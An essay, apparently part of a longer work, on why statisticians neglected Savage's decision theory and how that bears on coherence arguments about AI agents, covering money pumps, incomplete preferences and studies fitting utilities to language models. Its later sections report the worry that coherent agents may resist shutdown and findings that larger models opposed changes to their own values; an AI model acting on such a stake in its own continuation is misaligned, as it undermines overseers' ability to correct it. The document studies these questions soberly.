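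The American economist Herbert Simon doubted that people maximize anything in such cases. He thought they search until they find an option that is good enough. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, stays closer to Savage, with a decision-maker who looks only part of the way ahead and puts a subjective value on the position reached. All these approaches face a regress, because deciding how long to think also takes thought. At some point a person has to adopt a rule without calculating whether it is worthwhile.

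If the effort of analysis were the main reason practitioners neglect the theory, they would follow it more closely when more was at stake. Drug approval fits this explanation poorly. A few months of analysis would cost little compared with a trial, but the FDA still does not state a loss function.

### How probable the neglect would be

Let T be the claim that Savage's theory is the right standard for statisticians, and N the neglect that has actually occurred. By Bayes's theorem,

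odds on T after seeing N = odds on T before · Pr(N | T)/Pr(N | not T).

Even someone who refuses to give T a prior can ask about the last ratio. Let *q* be the probability that obstacles such as cost and habit would have caused the neglect whether or not the theory is right. Suppose that, without these obstacles, experts would follow a right theory and would reject a wrong one with probability *e*. Then

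Pr(N | T) = *q* and Pr(N | not T) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*e*.

If *e* is one half, the effect is as follows:

| Probability that obstacles alone cause neglect, *q* | Pr(N given T) | Pr(N given not T) | Odds on the theory are divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 5.5 |

If practitioners faced large obstacles to adopting a theory, their neglect of it is almost worthless as evidence against it. We can compare the rival explanations for the neglect by the patterns of adoption they predict.

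| Explanation | Prediction | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of inputs | People adopt the parts that need no personal prior or utility | Wald's sequential test, shrinkage, default priors | The FDA states no losses, although health statistics offer estimates |
| Computation | Use grows when computing gets easier | The growth of Bayesian methods after 1990 | Utilities stayed rare |
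| Audience | People who report to others avoid priors and losses, and people who decide use them | Scientists publish estimates and standard errors | Drug regulators decide, and mostly avoid both |
| Institutions | Old methods last where they were established first | The 2.5 per cent level and the two-trial convention | Machine learning was new and ignored the axioms too |
| Doubt about models | People test models against data and replace them | Predictive checks, held-out tests | Wald's sequential test spread although it assumes a model |
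| Error in the theory | People who understand it refuse it even when it is easy to follow | Cox, Birnbaum and Kiefer | Lindley and the later Savage gave up their earlier methods for it |

The arrival of sampling software was close to an experiment on why practitioners had neglected Bayesian methods. The methods then spread, so obstacles must have explained much of the neglect. But computation cannot have been the only obstacle, since most users took default priors and calculated a posterior without using it to choose an action.

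Habit also contributed to the neglect. Lindley observed in 1990 that Bayesian methods had advanced most in fields that Fisher's methods had not transformed between the wars, such as electrical engineering, while agriculture kept to Fisher. A flaw in the theory would not produce this pattern, because it would affect engineers as much as agronomists. Lindley also thought that most mathematical statisticians were technicians who worked within a system and rarely asked about the reasons for it.

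The neglect of decision theory in machine learning is harder to explain by habit, since no regulator or journal made researchers there use significance tests. They had powerful computers and liked using loss functions, but most relied on testing with held-out data instead of Savage's axioms. Their success is good evidence that people can predict well without the theory, but much weaker evidence that the theory is wrong.

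The obstacles to adopting the theory were large enough that neglect alone should barely lower anyone's opinion of it. The reasons informed critics gave are better evidence than the number of people who ignored it. Those critics seldom defended circular preferences. They objected mainly to requiring a precise probability for everything and to the claim that such probabilities are what science needs, so their rejection of the theory counts against these parts much more than against the rest.

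### The theory's success in economics

Economists made Savage's theory their standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Giocoli finds this puzzling, because Savage wrote for statisticians and failed to achieve his aim. Economists also had other decision rules to choose from. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa surveyed several that had their own axioms, including some for people who know nothing about the probabilities.

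Giocoli offers two explanations, both as conjectures. One is that economists had gradually come to define rationality as consistency instead of the pursuit of self-interest. They had already applied this standard to preferences, and Savage's work allowed them to extend it to beliefs.

The other is that economists learned the theory from business schools. Allen Wallis, who had taken the Navy's problem to Wald, became dean of Chicago's business school. At Harvard, Robert Schlaifer, a historian by training, unexpectedly had to teach statistics to business students. He decided that the frequentist textbooks did not help managers make decisions, and worked out a Bayesian decision theory without knowing of Savage's. He and Raiffa taught it together, and Raiffa also ran an eleven-month programme for 40 management professors, among them future deans of Stanford, Harvard and Northwestern. Kiefer's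 less flattering explanation was that the Bayesian approach was popular in business schools because managers have to act quickly and it gives them a simple recipe.

Economists used the theory to model other people's choices. An economist who writes a model assumes a prior and a utility function for each person in it instead of eliciting them, and she loses nothing if real people would have chosen differently. When economists analyse their own data, they mostly use the same tests and estimates as everyone else, as Manski complained. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that the theory is a good guide to inference. The contrast does support the explanation that practitioners neglect the theory because its inputs are hard to obtain, since people with the same training used it when they could assume the inputs and avoided it when they had to find them.

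Schlaifer's case is better evidence for the theory as a norm. He wanted to help managers decide, had no stake in Savage's programme, and arrived at much the same method. But those managers had their own money at risk and didn't need to convince readers with different priors, so we can learn little from his experience about scientific reports.

### When refusal by experts is strong evidence

Neglect would count heavily against a normative theory if the experts understood it, were able to follow it, and lost money through their own errors. Experts who understand a theory are more likely to notice a flaw in it, which raises *e*. If they are also able to follow it, and lose money when they wrongly reject it, obstacles and habit are less likely to explain their neglect, which lowers *q*. With *e* at 90 per cent and *q* at 10 per cent, neglect would divide the odds in favour of the theory by about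 nine.

Cox and Kiefer understood Savage's theory as well as anyone, but when they rejected it, the calculations were often impractical, and other people usually suffered the consequences of a wrong conclusion. A company that runs a spam filter can do the calculations and soon suffers from its own mistakes, but its programmers may never have read the axioms. Insurers also bear the losses from their own errors, but they adopted their Bayesian formula before de Finetti or Savage had proposed any axioms for them to accept or reject.

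## What the record implies for coherence arguments about AI agents

Some researchers who study AI risk expect machines to follow expected-utility theory, even though most statisticians never did. They argue that an agent whose choices violate the theory will throw away things it values, and that training and competition will remove this waste from any sufficiently capable machine. This worries them because an agent that maximizes expected utility may have reasons to gather resources and resist being shut down.

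### The money pump

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a talk that appeared as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He held that an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes's theorem, or others can exploit it, making it lose resources and gain nothing it values in return.

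The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. It is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza, and someone makes it three offers:

1. It pays a penny to swap the mushroom slice for pineapple.
2. It swaps the pineapple slice for onion, at no charge.
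3. It swaps the onion slice for mushroom, again at no charge.

The agent now has the slice it started with and a penny less. Its strategy is dominated, because refusing every offer would have left it better off in one respect it cares about and no worse off in any other. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. An agent that knew all three offers in advance could avoid this pump by refusing the onion slice, but the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has described more elaborate pumps for agents that look ahead.

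Incoherence can be wasteful even when there is no opponent. Suppose a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. He pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. By buying the machine instead of the transplant, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left. Once he can no longer improve his spending in this way, he acts roughly as if he put a single price on a life, even if he never thinks of a number.

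Yudkowsky extends the argument to gambles, using choices like those Allais put to Savage. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets to play, and a switch decides whether it plays for the certain $1 million or the 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain $1 million. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch, because it prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If it wins the toss, it pays another penny to move the switch back. It would have done better to leave the switch alone, whichever way the coin landed.

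Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. But he thinks a very intelligent machine might still look coherent to people, because they could not spot its remaining mistakes.

### What the theorems assume

Yudkowsky's examples illustrate the general claim but do not prove it, and he relies on older theorems for that. He writes that Wald's complete class theorem is "the real argument" for expected utility.

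| Result | What happens to an agent that violates it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| De Finetti on betting odds | An opponent can make it lose for certain | One price for buying or selling each ticket |
| Wald's complete class theorem (with finitely many states) | Another rule has risk at least as low in every state and lower in one | A numerical loss for each action in each state |
| Savage's theorem | No probabilities and utilities fit its choices | A ranking of every pair of acts |

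De Finetti's result concerns only beliefs, so a bettor with coherent odds could still have circular preferences among pizza toppings. Wald's theorem applies only to someone who already has a loss function. Savage's theorem does not specify any penalty for violating its postulates.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the results that writers on AI had cited and found none that derives expected-utility maximization from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone. They all either leave out or assume completeness, the ability to rank any two options. Savage's first postulate requires completeness, which Kiefer rejected.

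### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still prefers neither with the dollar added, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

She could still lose money. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her a dollar.

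Thornley points out that her preferences did not force her to make both swaps. She can follow a rule never to choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump of this kind without making it act against its preferences, if it knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead. But the agent must remember what it has turned down, and its choices will depend on its history. Someone with the same preferences who had owned only the album could accept the egg.

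One commenter replied that every theorem has assumptions and that a summary in plain English need not list them all. He offered a small proof that if an agent has a price for every possible swap, and no cycle of swaps makes it lose money overall, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it excludes only circular preferences. The commenter had already acknowledged that having a price for every swap assumes completeness. Since they agreed about the mathematics, their dispute was mainly over whether anyone had been misled.

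Another commenter asked for a concrete example of something that steers the future effectively but is neither Bayesian nor dominated. A firm whose two owners can each veto any project comes close. If a project would help one owner and hurt the other, the firm as a whole has no preference about it, even if the profit were slightly larger.

But gaps can also cost a firm like this money. Suppose the next project is equally likely to earn Ann £3 million and cost Bob £1 million, or to do the reverse. If they use their vetoes, neither gains anything, but if they agree beforehand to accept whichever project comes up, each can expect to gain £1 million. The firm then acts as if it were maximizing their total profit. So an agent with gaps can avoid money pumps and still have good reason to make many of its choices as if its preferences were complete.

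### Whether AI will avoid exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, is less worried than Thornley about completeness. He treats an AI system's preferences as a description of how it would choose, and suspects that the money pump for completeness works in that case. He finds a different gap in the argument, because no known money pump enforces continuity, one of the usual axioms, which rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a chance of some disaster, however small the chance. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a certain loss.

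Bales also doubts that capable systems will remove every weakness that a money pump could exploit. Companies, for example, face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards presumably keep this method because the risk of exploitation is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

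Coherence also protects an agent less than it seems to. Fraudsters can exploit an agent that satisfies every axiom by giving it false information, and investors can exploit it by knowing more than it does. Developers might therefore do better to teach a system about financial markets than to remove the last inconsistencies from its preferences. Bales concludes that training will probably push AI towards expected-utility maximization, mainly in situations that arise often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This claim is much weaker than the original, but he gives good reasons for it.

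Even a perfectly coherent machine might be hard to predict. A traveller who pays for three flights and ends up back home hasn't been exploited if she wanted the trip. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses this example to show that any behaviour could maximize some utility function, if the utilities can depend on the whole history of events. Lindley similarly defended Savage's postulates by counting regret as a consequence. The article still argues that coherence pushes agents towards pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that this pressure affects only agents whose own choices could thwart their preferences.

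### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Researchers have recently begun to measure how coherent AI systems are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They put each question in both orders and several times, because the answers varied. They then gave each outcome *x* a normally distributed utility with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*), and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

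Pr(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ([*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)]/√[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)]),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For example, if the means differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time.

The utilities matched the answers of larger models more closely. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25 per cent. Larger models also gave a lottery a value closer to the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

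Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Larger models' choices also showed more opposition to future changes to their own values.

This method cannot reveal a preferential gap, because the models had to answer A or B. To find one, a researcher has to improve an option slightly and see whether the choice changes, as with the dollar and the egg.

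### One hundred ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made such improvements to outcomes from the same collection. They wrote each outcome as a ladder of seven levels, from worst to best. One ladder might describe better and better treatments for a disease. After checking that the order was clear, they kept 100 ladders and compared every level with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. Improving an outcome should never make a coherent model choose it less often.

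On average, the models passed this test in 59.5 per cent of the comparisons between a ladder and another outcome. The results for the 16 versions tested ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. The models usually ranked the levels correctly, choosing the higher of two about 97 per cent of the time when shown both together. A model might therefore prefer level 5 to level 4, and level 4 to some other outcome, but prefer that outcome to level 5.

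The test is strict, because a model fails if it chooses a better level even one time fewer in 20 than a worse one. Most failures were small departures from a rising trend. But a model that rejects all seven levels every time passes without showing that it detected the improvements. A model with a preferential gap might choose arbitrarily and fail, even though its preferences don't contradict each other.

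Larger models were not consistently more coherent, but letting a model reason before it answered usually helped.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that reasoning helped. When they tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence directly, models that reasoned first satisfied these axioms more often. One small model, Qwen3-4B, chose between gambles almost exactly by their expected winnings. But like most people who face Ellsberg's urn, it strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown one. This would violate Savage's postulates if the model also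 preferred a known 50 per cent chance of losing to an unknown one, but it does not on its own.

### Preferences that do not affect effort

A utility function could describe a model's answers to a questionnaire without influencing anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices among policies and among numbers of lives saved in different groups. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

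They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on computer failures, and to translate Chinese texts. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs, one offering an outcome the model had ranked high and the other an outcome it had ranked low. Other language models judged the two entries without being told which outcome each was written for.

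| Change in the prompt | How often that entry won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when asked, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly did not improve their writing. An agent that maximized these utilities would have tried harder for the outcomes it preferred, if it believed the offer and expected effort to help. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, although the prospect of harmful outcomes did make their work worse. They could still have other goals that affect their behaviour, but the experiment shows that a utility function's good fit to stated choices is weak evidence of a goal.

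### Moral rankings that averaging creates

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness. Each model judged 12 sets of examples, which differed in severity and order of presentation, making 60 sets in all.

In 60 per cent of the sets, the answers a model favoured fitted a single ranking of the principles. Random choices on the 21 pairs would do so in about one set in 400, so the models' choices were far from random. But the model followed one ranking with at least 90 per cent probability for every pair in only 13 per cent of sets. In 22 per cent, its choices fitted a mixture of several rankings. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 cases.

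When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking. But averaging can create a ranking that the model never had, as in this invented example with three wrongs.

| Probability of judging | Original order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
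| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The model's judgments form a cycle under either order, but the averages rank A worst and C least bad. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders, which may have produced some of the coherence they found. However, Wasson and colleagues took each model's answer before it could reason, which probably made the models look less coherent than they can be.

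### Predictions that depend on the order of examples

Other researchers have tested the coherence of models' predictions. A language model can often continue a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, and some researchers have suggested that it does so by Bayesian inference. If the examples are exchangeable, a Bayesian's predictions cannot depend on their order. The predictions must also form a martingale, like the proportion of red balls in Pólya's urn.

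In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models satisfy the martingale property on simple artificial data such as coin flips. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, the models violated it, and Falck and colleagues concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

These violations do not by themselves allow a Dutch book. A model's successive predictions always multiply to give a probability for the whole sequence, so its bets on one sequence in one order are coherent in de Finetti's sense. The model has failed only to treat the examples as exchangeable. But an opponent who controls the order can profit from this failure. If the model prices a £1 ticket on heads at 60p after seeing the earlier tosses in one order, and at 70p after seeing the same tosses in another, he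 can buy the ticket in the first conversation and sell it back in the second, gaining 10p however the coin lands.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail these tests and ask how much the failures worsen predictions. Suppose the right probability is 50 per cent, and a model gives 40 per cent after seeing the examples in one order and 60 per cent after seeing them in another. Each prediction has an expected log loss 0.029 bits above the minimum, but the average of the two has no excess loss. Averaging predictions over orders never gives a higher expected loss than using one order picked at random.

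Two versions of the model Qwen2.5, given sequences of 256 symbols, had an excess loss of between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction compared with exact Bayesian predictions. A forecaster who gave a fair coin a 58 per cent chance of heads would have an excess loss of 0.020 bits. An error of that size would rarely matter to someone who wants a reasonable prediction, but a gambler could expect to profit by betting against it.

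Kim and colleagues had the model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting it with a few answers it had generated separately removed most of the drift. Stable averages are necessary for a martingale but do not prove that the predictions form one.

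Training on suitable data can bring a model much closer to the Bayesian answer. In Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, a network learned from simulated coin flips with a uniform prior on the chance of heads, much as TabPFN learns from simulated tables. After seeing 5 heads in 32 flips, it continued the sequence many times. The proportions of heads in these continuations closely matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 18 per cent. Its training rewarded accurate predictions for data that really were exchangeable, whereas internet text does not consistently train an ordinary language model to treat data as exchangeable.

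### Pressure on statisticians and on machines

If pressure reliably removed incoherence, it should have affected statisticians. For about a century they have used methods that violate Savage's postulates, often where a great deal of money was at stake. Yet it is hard to find a case of anyone running a money pump or a Dutch book against them. A scientist who reports a p-value does not have to accept bets on it, and other people usually suffer the consequences of a wrong conclusion.

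When people take advantage of statistical rules, they mostly do so in the ways Bales describes, as do the makers of useless drugs in Tetenov's model and the staff who stopped web tests when they liked the result. Strict error limits and sequential tests guard against both without making anyone's preferences coherent. Even where losses were quick and visible, as in web testing, people replaced only the method that was losing money.

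This record weakens the claim that competition makes agents coherent in general. It fits better with Bales's view that pressure changes the particular choices where someone notices the losses. But statisticians are an imperfect guide to machines, because some of the obstacles that kept statisticians from following Savage are much smaller for AI.

The difficulty of stating priors and utilities is one of these. A programmer can give a machine a numerical reward, and Ajayi and colleagues could ask a model roughly 420,000 questions about its preferences, far more than any statistician would answer. However, a reward for certain tasks does not rank everything that could happen. Zhou and Ackerman's results also show that a model's answers may be a poor guide to what it will work for.

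Limits on computation also matter less for machines, but they still apply. An agent that tracks 300 yes-or-no facts has more possible states to consider than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it will need small worlds and approximations, as people do. Habit matters less too, since a machine has no training in Fisher's methods to protect. But its developers have their own habits, and they mostly reward success on tasks without checking whether the system's choices are coherent.

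AI assistants also need to serve people who disagree. A model that advises millions of users may do better to report evidence, or to represent several moral views, than to act on one set of utilities. This reason is weaker for an agent that manages a single company's money.

A capable machine has the same reason as a human statistician to doubt its models and to test and replace its assumptions, because computing faster does not correct a list of hypotheses that are all wrong. If Kiefer and Thornley are right that a rational agent need not rank every pair of options, that applies to machines too.

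The coherence argument has more support when systems are trained on explicit objectives. The coin-flip network became nearly Bayesian because its training penalized every departure from the best prediction. Reasoning also made most models' choices more coherent, although developers presumably trained them to reason for problem-solving rather than coherence. Stronger models have since replaced the ones studied, so later systems may well be more coherent. But these results do not show that the improvement will continue until a single utility function covers everything a system does.

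The clearest difference between statisticians and machines is that machines face adversaries. An opponent can ask a model the same question thousands of times, change the wording or the order, and keep whichever answers he can use. He can also start a new conversation, where the model may have no record of what it turned down. Thornley's rule would then fail, because the model could give up the egg and the dollar in one conversation and accept the egg alone in another. A company whose agent trades on its behalf has good reason to prevent this, but it can do so by logging past offers and limiting what the agent may spend, which are both much easier than giving the agent complete preferences.
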